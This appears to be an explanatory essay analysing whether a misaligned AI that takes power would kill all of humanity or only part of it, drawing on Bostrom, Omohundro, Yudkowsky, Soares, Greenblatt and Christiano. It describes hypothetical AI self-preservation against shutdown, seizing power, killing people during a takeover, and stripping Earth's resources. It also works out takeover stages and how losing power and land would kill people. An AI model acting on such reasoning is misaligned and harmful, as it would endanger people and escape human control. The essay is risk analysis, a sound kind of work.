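# Would a resource-seeking AI kill everyone, or only some people?

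## What exactly is the question?

A resource-seeking AI is one that can serve its goals better with more matter, energy and computing power. Many writers on AI risk expect that such a system would take power from humanity if it became far more capable than people and its goals differed from ours. Many of them add that everyone would then die. That second prediction needs a separate argument, because an AI that held all the power could leave eight billion people alive, a few thousand, or none.

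People who expect an AI to take power think it would have instrumental reasons to do so, meaning that power would help it achieve some other goal. Suppose that a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't value steel or electricity for their own sake, but with more of them it can make more paperclips, and with spacecraft it can fetch more metal. It will also make more paperclips if nobody switches it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early printed version of this example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

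The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, who used it on a mailing list. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry from the forum LessWrong, he had in mind engineers who give an AI some other goal, while its internal processes produce one that looks arbitrary to any human. Such an AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Many readers instead pictured engineers who foolishly tell an AI to make paperclips, a reading Yudkowsky has since objected to. What happens afterwards is the same under both readings, since either AI could use more metal.

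An AI doesn't need feelings to do any of this. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which "aimed" at checkmate only in the sense that it compared moves by how well they fitted a plan ending in checkmate. He argues that control of the world would help with almost any ambitious aim, so a powerful enough AI with unintended aims would do best to defeat humanity. How many people would survive that defeat is a separate question.

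The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the general argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in the *AGI-08 Talk* (transcript published in 2009) was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it acts to prevent that. More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it acquires those too, with no prior concern about whom it hurts.

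Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its present name, instrumental convergence. He argues that some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal does not necessarily limit the resources an AI would use. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips can keep spending resources on checking that it has made 32, and then on checking that its checks were correct, as long as it has no better use for them.

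Bostrom cautioned that although we can predict that the agent will pursue the intermediate goals, its particular actions are much harder to foresee. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text from Omohundro's site, lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that others hold. Convergence explains why an AI would want the resources, but it doesn't imply that the AI would choose murder over the other methods.

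Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) based its case for danger on the same thesis. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives the conclusion as existential catastrophe, "i.e. the extinction of human civilization". A civilisation can end while many of its members are still alive, so even this wording doesn't specify how many people would die.

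### Four claims that run together

The most quoted sentence on the subject comes from a 2008 book chapter by Yudkowsky. In the version given in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014), the AI neither loves you nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". People who conclude from this that the AI would kill everyone may mean any of four things, and evidence that would settle one often has no bearing on another.

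They may mean that the AI cannot reach its goal while anyone lives. This necessity claim is plainly false for some goals, such as making 32 paperclips. It is less clear for an open-ended goal such as making as many paperclips as possible, because no particular number completes the goal. Taken literally, the largest possible number does require every atom, including the ones in our bodies. But then the claim means only that an AI that spared people would fall short of a theoretical maximum, perhaps by very little. A single workable plan that leaves survivors refutes the necessity claim. To establish it, someone would have to show that the mere existence of people blocks the goal, for instance because they would always be able to undo the AI's work.

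The best-plan claim is weaker. It grants that the AI could succeed with people around but holds that it would get more by killing them all. In a list of propositions that Yudkowsky put to the economist Bryan Caplan, he called leaving you alive an opportunity cost, meaning that the AI gives up whatever it could have made from you (quoted in Caplan 2016). Bostrom's 2012 version was conditional. In it, an AI built to calculate the digits of pi turns on humanity if it expects more digits from destroying people than from continuing to cooperate with them. Whether that condition holds depends on how the AI's gains from killing everyone compare with its losses. It would gain the matter and energy in people and in the places where they live, and it would remove a possible threat. It would lose the effort spent on killing, which includes finding the last survivors, and whatever living people could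 still do for it. Physics, engineering and economics all affect this comparison. The size of any net gain also matters, because a very small preference for letting people live could outweigh a very small gain.

The side-effect claim is that the AI's activities would kill people even though it gains nothing from their deaths. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). If an AI encloses the Sun to capture its light, the Earth freezes and people die without the AI attacking anyone. This is the natural claim to make about an indifferent AI, one that gives no weight to whether humans survive. It depends on how thoroughly and how fast large-scale construction would ruin the Earth as a habitat, and on whether the AI would use any resources to prevent the deaths.

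People discussing this question easily switch between the side-effect claim and the best-plan claim, and Soares's post uses both. The difference matters if, for example, a few hundred people survive the catastrophe in a bunker on land the AI has no use for. The AI would have a reason to go after them if killing everyone was part of its plan, but not if the deaths were a side effect. So anyone who argues for extinction from side effects alone has to show that the side effects would reach every person even if the AI targets no one.

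The last possibility is the hostility claim, that the AI wants people dead as an end in itself. Yudkowsky explicitly denies it, and most of this literature doesn't rely on it. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks it is unlikely to be a large factor, though not negligible. He argues that because humans are highly salient in an AI's training, a misaligned AI might end up with preferences about humans in particular, and some of these could be preferences for killing them or changing them beyond recognition. Studies of how training shapes an AI's goals would help to test this claim. Calculations about atoms and sunlight would not, because an AI of this kind would kill people even if it lost resources by doing so.

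### From disempowerment to extinction

The question is about what happens if there is an AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. Whether a takeover will happen is a separate dispute. Greenblatt excludes from takeover cases in which AIs acquire their power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals, and cases in which digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

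At a minimum, an AI takeover would disempower humans, meaning they would permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they die. In the mildest outcomes, nothing else happens, and people live on under arrangements they cannot change. In worse outcomes, some people die, perhaps in the fighting, or most people do, perhaps because the places they lived in become uninhabitable. In more extreme outcomes, the AI destroys the biosphere but keeps some humans in a shelter, or scans their brains and keeps them as uploads, which are working copies of a person's mind that run on a computer. Extinction, the most extreme outcome, means that every human dies, so a takeover that leaves even a few thousand people alive in a sealed enclosure does not count, however bleak their lives may be.

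Writers count the cases near that end differently. Greenblatt does not count uploading as death if the person consents, or would be fine with it on reflection. He does count uploading someone who would reject it, and rewiring a person's brain without consent so that they become someone very different, for example to make everybody approve of the AI. His figures for deaths can therefore be higher or lower than the number of dead bodies. He defines extinction as every human being dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He still counts it as extinction if an AI later creates new, unrelated humans.

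Soares uses the word "death" more broadly. In the discussion under his post, he calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but if it then built an improved facsimile of humanity, he would still count humanity as killed. He also finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but every continuation of humanity he finds plausible involves something he counts "pretty squarely" as death. If an AI copied everyone's minds into a pleasant simulation, with their agreement, and then destroyed their bodies, nobody would have died by Greenblatt's rules, though it seems everybody would have in Soares's sense.

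Captivity causes a similar difficulty. Another participant in that discussion objected that people in an alien zoo are in much the same position as people the AI leaves alone while it takes the rest of the universe, which is the outcome Soares had argued against. Soares answered that he had been writing about an AI with no concern for people at all, and that alien buyers were a different subject. Two people can thus expect the same events and still answer differently when asked whether the AI kills us.

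### Before, during and after the takeover

The AI's reasons for killing or sparing people also change with time, and it helps to keep three periods apart.

Before its takeover is secure, an AI may still lose. It may depend on people for electricity and chips, and they may be able to shut it down. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the standard account of AI drives overstates the danger at this stage because it assumes a very powerful system. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is less likely to win a conflict, so it has less reason to start one when it could cooperate. Failed attempts to take power could still kill many people, as Greenblatt points out, and if there are many rogue AIs, it is more likely that one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic.

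During the takeover, any killing would be a means of winning. Greenblatt thinks the AIs could kill a majority of humanity or almost no one at this stage. He expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, since they would find it harder to be sure of winning without mass killing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares, adds that a weak AI might make threats and carry them out to get people to back down. But an AI might also want human allies for a transitional period, which would give it a reason to kill fewer people.

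The next stage is industrial expansion, the rapid growth of AI-run mines, factories, power plants and computers. By then people have already lost, so killing them would not affect who wins. Their survival depends on whether the construction leaves them anywhere to live, and whether the AI will give up the share of its eventual resources needed to keep them alive. Greenblatt expects that an AI with full power and no motive at all to keep humans alive would kill all of them at this stage, probably as a by-product of the expansion.

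An argument that holds for one period can fail for the next. Killing billions might be the surest way for an AI to win a war for control but serve no purpose ten years later. An AI that took power without bloodshed might still make the planet unlivable through its construction projects. The argument that an AI would wipe out humans because they are a threat therefore depends on how much of a threat they would be in each period.

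### Does the answer matter?

Greenblatt and Christiano have both argued against the view that takeover almost certainly means death for everyone, but both say the question matters little in practice. Greenblatt writes that your actions probably shouldn't change much whether you expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, or whether you put the chance of literal extinction at 10% or 90%. (These figures are illustrations, not his estimates.) His reason is that humans would be disempowered in any case, and the long-run future would probably be much worse. Christiano hasn't thought about the question very much, because he finds the probability that billions die unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and because he cares a great deal about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, not only about whether people literally die. Soares disagrees with both of them about the likely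 outcome but is, if anything, less interested in the details, because he mostly wants the future of the physical universe to go well.

The participant who raised the alien zoo thought this attitude overlooks that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The participant argued that a writer who believes survival is fairly likely, but tells the public that death is nearly certain because that is more persuasive, is deceiving them. Similarly, climate activists should not say that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that his wording misled anybody. He also doubted that most people have these preferences, and guessed that many who say they do would find on reflection that they were mistaken.

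The point about honesty seems right whatever one thinks of the galaxies, since a person who hears "everyone dies" will take it as a forecast about their own life. The case for indifference in practice is good when the decision is whether to risk a takeover at all. Someone who finds a 10% chance of billions of deaths intolerable doesn't need a more precise estimate. The case is weaker when the choice is between different protective measures. Greenblatt mentions that some interventions would not stop a takeover in the long run but could still reduce deaths from failed attempts along the way. The value of those interventions depends on when people would die and from what causes.

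## What would an AI gain from the places where people live?

Readers can check Yudkowsky's claim about atoms against figures for what human bodies contain. Iron is a fair test, since an AI that builds machines would need a lot of it.

### The atoms in people

An adult body contains about 4 grams of iron, according to *Role of Dietary Flavonoids in Iron Homeostasis*. A 2026 review, *Placental Iron Homeostasis*, gives a range of 3.3 to 5.0 grams for adults in Western countries. At 4 grams each, the world's roughly 8.2 billion people contain about 33,000 tonnes of iron, a slight overestimate because children have less. The world produced 1,849 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025 (worldsteel, 2026). At that rate, steelworks produce 33,000 tonnes in a little over nine minutes.

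Ordinary rock is an even larger source. Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust by weight, so a cube of average rock about 60 metres on a side holds as much iron as the whole human population. People would also be harder to collect than rock, because they can run away and fight back. Humans are a minor source of carbon too. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which humans account for 0.06 billion and termites for about 0.05 billion.

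These figures don't refute Soares's version of the argument. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he says that an indifferent AI can harvest both a large source and a small one. A source is worth harvesting if it yields more than collecting it uses up. By that test, the iron in our bodies could still be worth collecting once the AI has used up everything easier. But human bodies would be close to the last iron on Earth that it collected, after the scrapyards, the mines and a great deal of plain rock. Long before then, its digging would have destroyed the farms and water supplies that people live on.

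Soares also compares us to cows. He thinks one big reason people haven't taken cows apart for materials is that we can't yet rebuild the parts into anything more useful to us than a cow. A capable enough AI could turn the materials in people into something more useful to it. But it could presumably also make useful things from seawater, air and limestone, which together contain the elements that make up most of the body, so this ability gives it no special reason to start with us.

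The order wouldn't matter if the AI converted everything at nearly the same moment. People who picture this usually imagine "grey goo", swarms of microscopic machines that build copies of themselves out of whatever they touch. One participant in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that the expectation of certain death depends heavily on this scenario, and argued that we don't necessarily die if such machines prove hard to build or the AI finds an easier strategy.

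### The energy in living things

Soares's second argument is that the AI would burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalls that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight over a square metre for a day, but he warns that the figure is from memory and that he hasn't done the calculation for years.

The calculation uses published estimates of biomass and round textbook values for energy. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that living things contain about 470 billion tonnes of carbon on land and 6 billion in the sea. The rest of their total is mostly in microbes deep underground and beneath the seabed. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) uses a ratio of 2.25 grams of dry matter per gram of carbon. Dry plant matter releases about 19 megajoules per kilogram when burned, and an average square metre of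 the Earth's surface receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight a day, allowing for nights, winters and clouds.

| | Carbon in living things (billion tonnes) | Dry matter per square metre | Heat from burning it | Equivalent in sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 470 | 7.1 kg | 136 MJ | about 8.5 days |
| Sea | 6 | 0.04 kg | 0.7 MJ | about 1 hour |
| Whole planet | 550 | 2.4 kg | 46 MJ | about 3 days |

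The figure Soares remembered is about right for land but about three times too high for the whole planet, because the ocean covers 71% of the surface and holds very little life by weight. Both results are rough. Living matter is about half water, and boiling that off would use perhaps an eighth of the heat. But a good power station turns around 40% of its heat into electricity, while a typical solar panel converts around 20% of the light. An AI that wanted electricity would therefore get about two weeks' worth from the land instead of eight days'.

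Burning a forest provides energy only once, while sunlight is a continuing supply. When a commenter on Soares's post pointed this out, another replied that the AI might as well burn the biosphere first and then put solar panels on the cleared ground. That seems right for an AI with no other considerations, but it would gain only a head start of a week or two. Soares thinks even a small speed-up has value, because the AI's probes could reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range. Christiano, in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, calls the gain a rounding error compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping the Earth habitable.

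An AI that had just taken over might value the fuel more. By the same arithmetic, the living matter on land holds about 20,000 exajoules, some thirty times the energy humanity uses in a year. But the AI would need an enormous fleet of machines to cut, dry and haul the wood, whereas coal mines and gas wells are already running. Haste would matter most if several AIs were fighting one another. Christiano says a lead of a few days wouldn't give the AIs as a group more resources in the long run, but it could give one of them a much larger share. He thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage.

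Human bodies are negligible as fuel, since all of them together would yield about as much energy as the Earth's surface receives from the Sun in half a minute. If the AI burned the whole biosphere, people would starve, but most of that fuel is not food. According to Bar-On and colleagues, stems and tree trunks make up about 70% of plant matter, and crops only about 2%. An AI could therefore burn nearly all the fuel and leave the fields alone. Apart from the damage to the climate, the first people to lose their livelihood would then be those who live off the forest.

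### What is worth taking

The objects people have made are a more promising target than the people. Elhacham and colleagues estimated that these objects weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020, which is roughly 130 tonnes for each person alive and about equal to the dry weight of all living things. The total had been doubling about every 20 years and was growing by some 30 billion tonnes a year. Nearly all of this mass came out of the ground as rock and minerals. Human industry grew to this size without using living bodies as its raw material, and an AI's industry could do the same.

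Most of the 1.1 trillion tonnes would not interest an AI much, because the total is mainly concrete and loose stone, and an AI could get gravel anywhere. *Material and carbon implications of future mobility infrastructure expansion around the world* puts roads, railways and other transport structures at about 355 billion tonnes, of which 74% is gravel and similar material. *Gridded material stocks in China* puts that country's stock at 219 billion tonnes in 2020, with nearly 99% of it in buildings and infrastructure.

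Metal is worth more, because someone has already spent the energy to extract it from ore. *Recycling fossil infrastructure for cleaner energy transitions* estimates that the world's fossil-fuel infrastructure alone contains 1.34 billion tonnes of steel, about a quarter of it in power plants. That is about 40,000 times the iron in all human bodies combined, and it is in large pieces at known locations. But it equals only about nine months of steel production at the present rate, so an AI that could build steelworks quickly would not save much time by melting it down.

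An AI would gain far more from working machines. A chip factory or a power station takes years to build, and an AI that has just seized power has few of its own. The participant who doubted the grey goo picture expected an AI at this stage to keep using human infrastructure for whatever that infrastructure already does well, since replacing it all would not be the best use of the AI's effort. On this view, the AI would keep the power stations but change who gets the electricity.

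Existing infrastructure would then become less valuable to the AI. Suppose it starts with only the world's present power stations and doubles its total generating capacity every year. After ten years, the old stations would supply about a thousandth of its power. It would lose little by handing them back to people, if there were still people to use them. Inhabited land, however, would become more valuable. The AI could easily expand into deserts and wasteland while most of them were empty, but as it filled them, the remaining farms and villages would become more attractive. People who depend on machines are therefore in most danger early in the expansion, while people who depend only on land are in danger later.

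### How the losses would kill

Taking a chip factory would kill nobody directly, but taking a city's electricity to run more computers could kill many people, even if the AI never attacked them. Patients on ventilators would die within hours of the backup power failing, and people who need dialysis within days or weeks. Water pumps would stop, so tall buildings would lose their water first and whole cities soon afterwards. People would drink from rivers polluted with untreated sewage, and many would die of cholera and dysentery.

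Hunger would take longer to set in. Shops in a large city hold a few days' food and depend on lorries, fuel and refrigeration to restock. If the AI took the fuel and vehicles for its own construction, food would rot in one region while people starved in another. Countries that import most of their grain would run short first. The next harvests would bring a second shortage. A large share of the world's grain depends on nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make mainly from natural gas. Farmers without fertiliser, diesel or electric irrigation pumps would harvest much less, and they would have little means of sending it to the cities.

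An AI would want water and farmland in order to expand. Data centres and many power stations evaporate water to stay cool, and an AI that diverted a river to supply them would leave irrigated farms downstream without a crop. Solar collectors need open, sunny ground. Deserts have plenty of it, but farmland is already flat and clear, with roads and power lines nearby. Collectors dense enough to catch most of the light would leave too little for crops underneath. People who had survived the loss of electricity and fuel by growing their own food would not survive losing their water or land unless they could move.

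Some people would therefore be much more likely to die than others. A resident of a big city who can't grow food has little chance of surviving once grid power and lorry deliveries stop permanently. A subsistence farmer who saves seed, relies on rain and works with hand tools might notice little at first. So might hunter-gatherers, as long as the forest or coast they use remains intact. Islanders' chances would depend on whether their community lives by fishing and gardening or imports most of its food and fuel by ship. Those who rely on imports would be among the first to starve.

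Another participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* made a similar point. Humans are biologically much the same as they were 200,000 years ago, so the species can live without technology. But most of the eight billion people now alive depend on a global supply chain, and destroying it might be no better for them than a deliberate massacre.

As a rough guide, about a billion people lived on Earth in 1800, before electricity grids, railways and synthetic fertiliser. If the same number survived today, about seven in eight people would die. Better crop varieties could raise the number of survivors. But in 1800 most people knew how to farm and owned the animals and tools for it, and they didn't have billions of starving neighbours. Refugees from the cities would strip the nearest fields, eat the seed and spread disease. A large majority would probably die, though perhaps not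 in the remotest places. If one person in a thousand lived, about eight million people would remain.

This is the strongest argument that a takeover would kill most people but not everyone. The AI would have a use for what it took, at least in the early years, and would not need to hunt anyone down. It is weaker as an argument that everyone would die, because the people who depend least on machines often live on the land an AI would want least.

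### Would the expansion stop at the cities?

People who expect extinction reply that the AI would take the best sites first and then the next best, and that its goals would give it no reason to stop while useful land remained. Rapid growth would also make the remaining land disappear suddenly. Suppose solar collectors cover 1% of the world's land and their area doubles every year. They would cover all of it in under seven years, but half would still be free a year before the end. A remote village could therefore be safe for most of that period and still be destroyed by the end of it.

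Remote land has value too. A square kilometre of island receives about 185 megawatts of sunlight on average. Panels that converted a fifth of it would supply 37 megawatts, enough for a fair-sized data centre. An AI whose factories could easily make panels and ships would have some reason to cover the island with panels.

The participant who doubted the grey goo picture said that an AI has only so many machines at a given time and can attend to only so many things, so burning the biosphere in Antarctica, for example, might take too much work. People would like to be rid of many ants but leave most of them alone because killing them isn't worth the effort. A critic replied that an AI short of machines would build more, and that it could work in many places at once, so the effort would be trivial compared with the resources it gained.

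The critic is right about an AI that has finished its easier projects and still wants more. Machines can build more machines, so a shortage of them cannot last forever. But while it lasts, sending a machine to a poor site means not using it at a better one, even if the poor site would eventually be worth the effort. So the legwork argument can show why remote people might survive longer, but not why they would be safe permanently. They would be safe for much longer if asteroids or the planet Mercury offered the AI better sites than the last habitable valleys.

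The effect of humans on other species is the closest real example of such an expansion. People who drain a marsh to grow wheat usually have nothing against the frogs. The frogs die because they lived in the marsh, and a species found in no other marsh dies out. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total plant matter on Earth has fallen by about half since civilisation began. They also estimate that wild land mammals now have about a seventh of the mass they had before a wave of extinctions between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, in which about half of the large species disappeared. Hunting caused some of these losses, so the figures overstate the effect of habitat loss alone.

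The comparison gives some support to both sides. Half of the large land mammals died out without anyone planning it, but the other half survived, many of them on land that farmers never wanted. Humans are also harder to wipe out than a frog confined to one marsh, because we live on every continent, eat almost anything and can move when a place becomes uninhabitable. If an AI took over the Earth only as thoroughly as people have, some humans would very probably survive.

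An AI could destroy far more of the living world than people have, though. People need crops, livestock, timber and breathable air, so even their most careless expansion has left much of nature alive. Machines that run on sunlight and build with rock need none of these things, so an indifferent AI would have no reason of its own to stop when half the plants were gone, or to leave the poorer half of the land to whoever still lived there.

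## Would it leave Earth for iron and energy elsewhere?

Land that an AI would eventually clear is safe while the AI has better places to build, and there is plenty of room in space. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose neural networks powered early speech recognition on smartphones, has argued for years that most advanced AIs will go there. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he wrote that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots, and that it offers far more resources than the thin layer of the Earth that supports life, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He thinks some AIs will stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it, but most will find space more interesting.

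He expects this soon. In 2016 he forecast that trillions of self-replicating robot factories would occupy the asteroid belt by 2050, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. At a United Nations summit the next year, he said that AIs would expand "in a way where humans cannot follow", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He argues in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AIs need matter and energy to build more and bigger AIs, and that almost all of both is in space. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023), he says that AIs that don't go "won't have an impact".

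That may be true across the galaxy, but an AI that stayed on Earth could be tiny compared with those in space and still be large enough to cover every continent with solar panels.

Schmidhuber also doubts that AIs would care enough about us to harm us. In a 2017 interview with the consultancy BCG, he said that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, so superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another. People are smarter than ants but haven't killed them off, and he notes that all ants together still weigh about as much as all humans. But people kill huge numbers of ants whenever they dig foundations or plough a field. The comparison therefore gives some reason to expect humanity to survive as a species, but hardly any reason to expect a particular city to survive.

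Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who wants to speed up the development of space so that humans and AIs compete less for scarce resources. He doesn't assume that AIs would move there without encouragement.

### Iron, sunlight and gravity

The table uses round textbook values to show how good the sites off Earth are. The asteroid figures are based on the assumption that iron makes up a fifth of an asteroid's mass, which is typical of common meteorites.

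| | Iron (million trillion tonnes) | Energy to lift 1 kg clear of its gravity | Average sunlight per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's crust | 1.3 | 63 MJ | 185 W at ground level |
| Mercury | 220 | 9 MJ | 9,100 W in nearby space |
| Asteroid belt | 0.5 | under 0.2 MJ | 190 W |

The asteroid belt contains enough iron for about 260 million years of steelmaking at the present rate, but the Earth's crust contains more than twice as much. Because the belt is so far from the Sun, a solar panel there would receive only about as much light as an average panel on the Earth's surface, even with nights and clouds included. Mercury is much more attractive, since it is mostly metal and a panel in space nearby would receive about fifty times as much light as one on the Earth's surface. The Earth as a whole has nearly nine times as much iron as Mercury, though most of it is in the core, thousands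 of kilometres down.

The other difference is gravity. An object needs a speed of 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth, which is about 63 megajoules of kinetic energy per kilogram. That is roughly three times the energy steelmakers use to make a kilogram of steel from ore. Rockets use much more, because most of what they lift is their own fuel. An AI that wanted to build in space would therefore prefer iron from Mercury or an asteroid to iron from the Earth. But if it wanted to build on the Earth, it would have no such reason to look elsewhere.

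Energy is a better reason for an AI to leave. The Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, while the sunlight that reaches Earth is only about 9,000 times as much. Fuel on Earth wouldn't close the gap for long. Fusing all the deuterium (a form of hydrogen) in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun emits in half a day.

An AI that burned so much fuel here would also have to get rid of the heat. The Earth can cool only by radiating into space, and it radiates more only when it is warmer. Extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the planet absorbs, which is about sixty times humanity's present energy use, would warm it by about 0.7°C, and 10% would warm it by about 7°C. An AI that started from our present energy use and doubled its power output every year would reach 1% in six years and 10% in a little over nine. In space, it could keep adding radiators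 as it grew.

Schmidhuber is right that a very large AI industry would have to be mostly in space. But machines tolerate heat much better than wheat does, so many people would lose their harvests before the Earth became inconveniently warm for computers.

### Going to space without leaving Earth

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares imagines someone asking why the AI wouldn't mine asteroids instead of bothering us. He again answers that it can harvest both the asteroids and Earth. An AI can copy itself, so it can run a mine on Mercury while still running one on Earth. Soares repeated on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would tend to die as a side effect, and additional mines on Mercury would not prevent that.

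Humans already behave somewhat like this. We have long known that the asteroids are full of metal, but we still get our iron ore from places like Western Australia because digging it up there is far cheaper. Mining in space would be easier for an AI than for us, since robots don't need air, water or food. But strip mining on Earth would also be easier for an AI than for us, so its choice would depend on which of the two takes it fewer resources.

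An AI that had just seized power would start with Earth, because all the chip factories and nearly all the power stations are here, together with the roads, ports and spare parts that keep them running. It would have to use these to build its first rockets and space factories. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) considers the same choice for a human-run robotic industry and grants that Earth would be the easier and cheaper place to start. The paper still recommends space, where the main benefit is "real estate that biology does not need", because industry on Earth could not grow a thousandfold, or even tenfold, without great harm to ecosystems.

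Avoiding harm to ecosystems is a good reason for people to move their factories off the planet. An AI indifferent to that harm would need another reason to leave, such as sunlight or cooling.

An AI might not need to build much on Earth before expanding into space. According to a page from Elon University, the roboticist Hans Moravec thought a small "seed colony" of robots could start an industry in space and make everything else, including more robots, from local ore and sunlight. If he was right, an AI could send a seed to Mercury within a few years, and most of its later growth would happen there. People on Earth might then face only a modest amount of new industry for some time.

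However, Moravec did not think the distance would keep people safe. In his scenario, a company goes bankrupt and leaves its robots in space with nobody in charge, where they become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Competition makes them evolve quickly, and they become a serious problem for the comfortable humans back on Earth. His scenario doesn't depend on an AI takeover, but it shows that an industry that starts far away can come back. An AI's departure would save people permanently only if the AI turned to space while the Earth was still habitable and afterwards wanted nothing that destroyed the planet's air, soil or light.

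### Taking Mercury apart

Earth could lose its sunlight even if the machines left and never returned. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that capture most of its energy. Engineers usually picture a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

*Eternity in Six Hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 2013) examines how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. This would take a great deal of power, so the paper proposes taking Mercury apart and turning it into solar collectors around the Sun.

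In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, mining Mercury begins with one square kilometre of solar collectors. The collectors power machines that dig up rock and launch it into space, where factories turn it into thin mirrors and generators. These form new collectors, which send energy back to Mercury so the machines can lift more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors turn a third of the light into usable energy and that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material. They allow five years to turn a load of rock into working collectors, and assume that half of the planet's mass is suitable for making them. That half would be enough to surround the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with the equivalent of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

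On these assumptions, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years, and most of the planet is removed in the last four. Energy isn't a serious obstacle, because pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes only as much energy as the Sun emits in about 80 minutes. The machinery is more uncertain, because nobody has built a factory that can make all its own parts, even on Earth. The 31-year figure is therefore what physics allows if the engineering works. A superintelligence might do it faster, or might find that some step takes much longer than five years.

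People on Earth would notice very little for most of this time. If the collectors' orbits are spread evenly around the Sun, they block about the same share of Earth's sunlight as of the Sun's total light. Because the swarm grows exponentially, that share stays tiny for roughly the first 27 years and then rises to nearly all of it within a few more. Crops would fail soon afterwards, and people would have only stored food and whatever they could grow under lamps.

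Soares expects the Earth to freeze, but that depends on what the AI does with its waste heat. Collectors that absorb sunlight get warm and give off infrared. If they radiated it evenly in every direction, a good deal of the Sun's energy would still reach us as infrared, and the surface might stay fairly warm. Crops would fail either way, because plants can't grow on that kind of infrared.

Solar collectors on the ground, if they doubled every year, could cover the world's land long before a 31-year project on Mercury dimmed the Sun. Christiano, in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks the by-products of rapid industry on Earth are much more important than the Dyson swarm, and more plausible. The heat calculation supports him. The swarm matters more if the AI builds little on Earth, because the swarm could still end farming far from any AI factory.

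Once the swarm of solar collectors was finished, Earth's gravity would no longer deter the AI from using the planet as material. Lifting a kilogram from the surface out of Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules, which a square metre of collector at Earth's distance from the Sun, working at one-third efficiency, gathers in under two days. Taking the entire Earth apart would require about a week of the Sun's full output. Mercury's iron takes less energy to obtain, so the AI has a reason to start there, but that wouldn't be a reason to spare Earth once Mercury ran out.

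### The price of daylight

An AI could build its swarm and still let some light through to the Earth. To find out how much it would give up, compare the area of the Earth's disc with the area over which sunlight has spread by the time it gets here. The Earth's radius is 6,371 km, and its distance from the Sun is about 149.6 million km, so the share is

π × 6,371² ÷ (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

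or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Schmidhuber's "less than a billionth" is correct.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because Earth's share is small. He is replying to people who want AI development to go as fast as possible and who say that the Solar System is big enough for everyone. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH, who had about $170 billion at the time. Arnault would not send you $77.18 just because he is rich, though that sum is the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's share is of the Sun's light.

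Yudkowsky explains that he means only that Arnault's wealth lets him spend $77 on an expensive cookie without giving him a reason to. Some readers had taken this as an attack on Arnault's generosity. Whether Arnault buys the cookie depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Careless spending wouldn't help you much either. If Arnault handed out $77 at random until he was bankrupt, he would pay for about 2.2 billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

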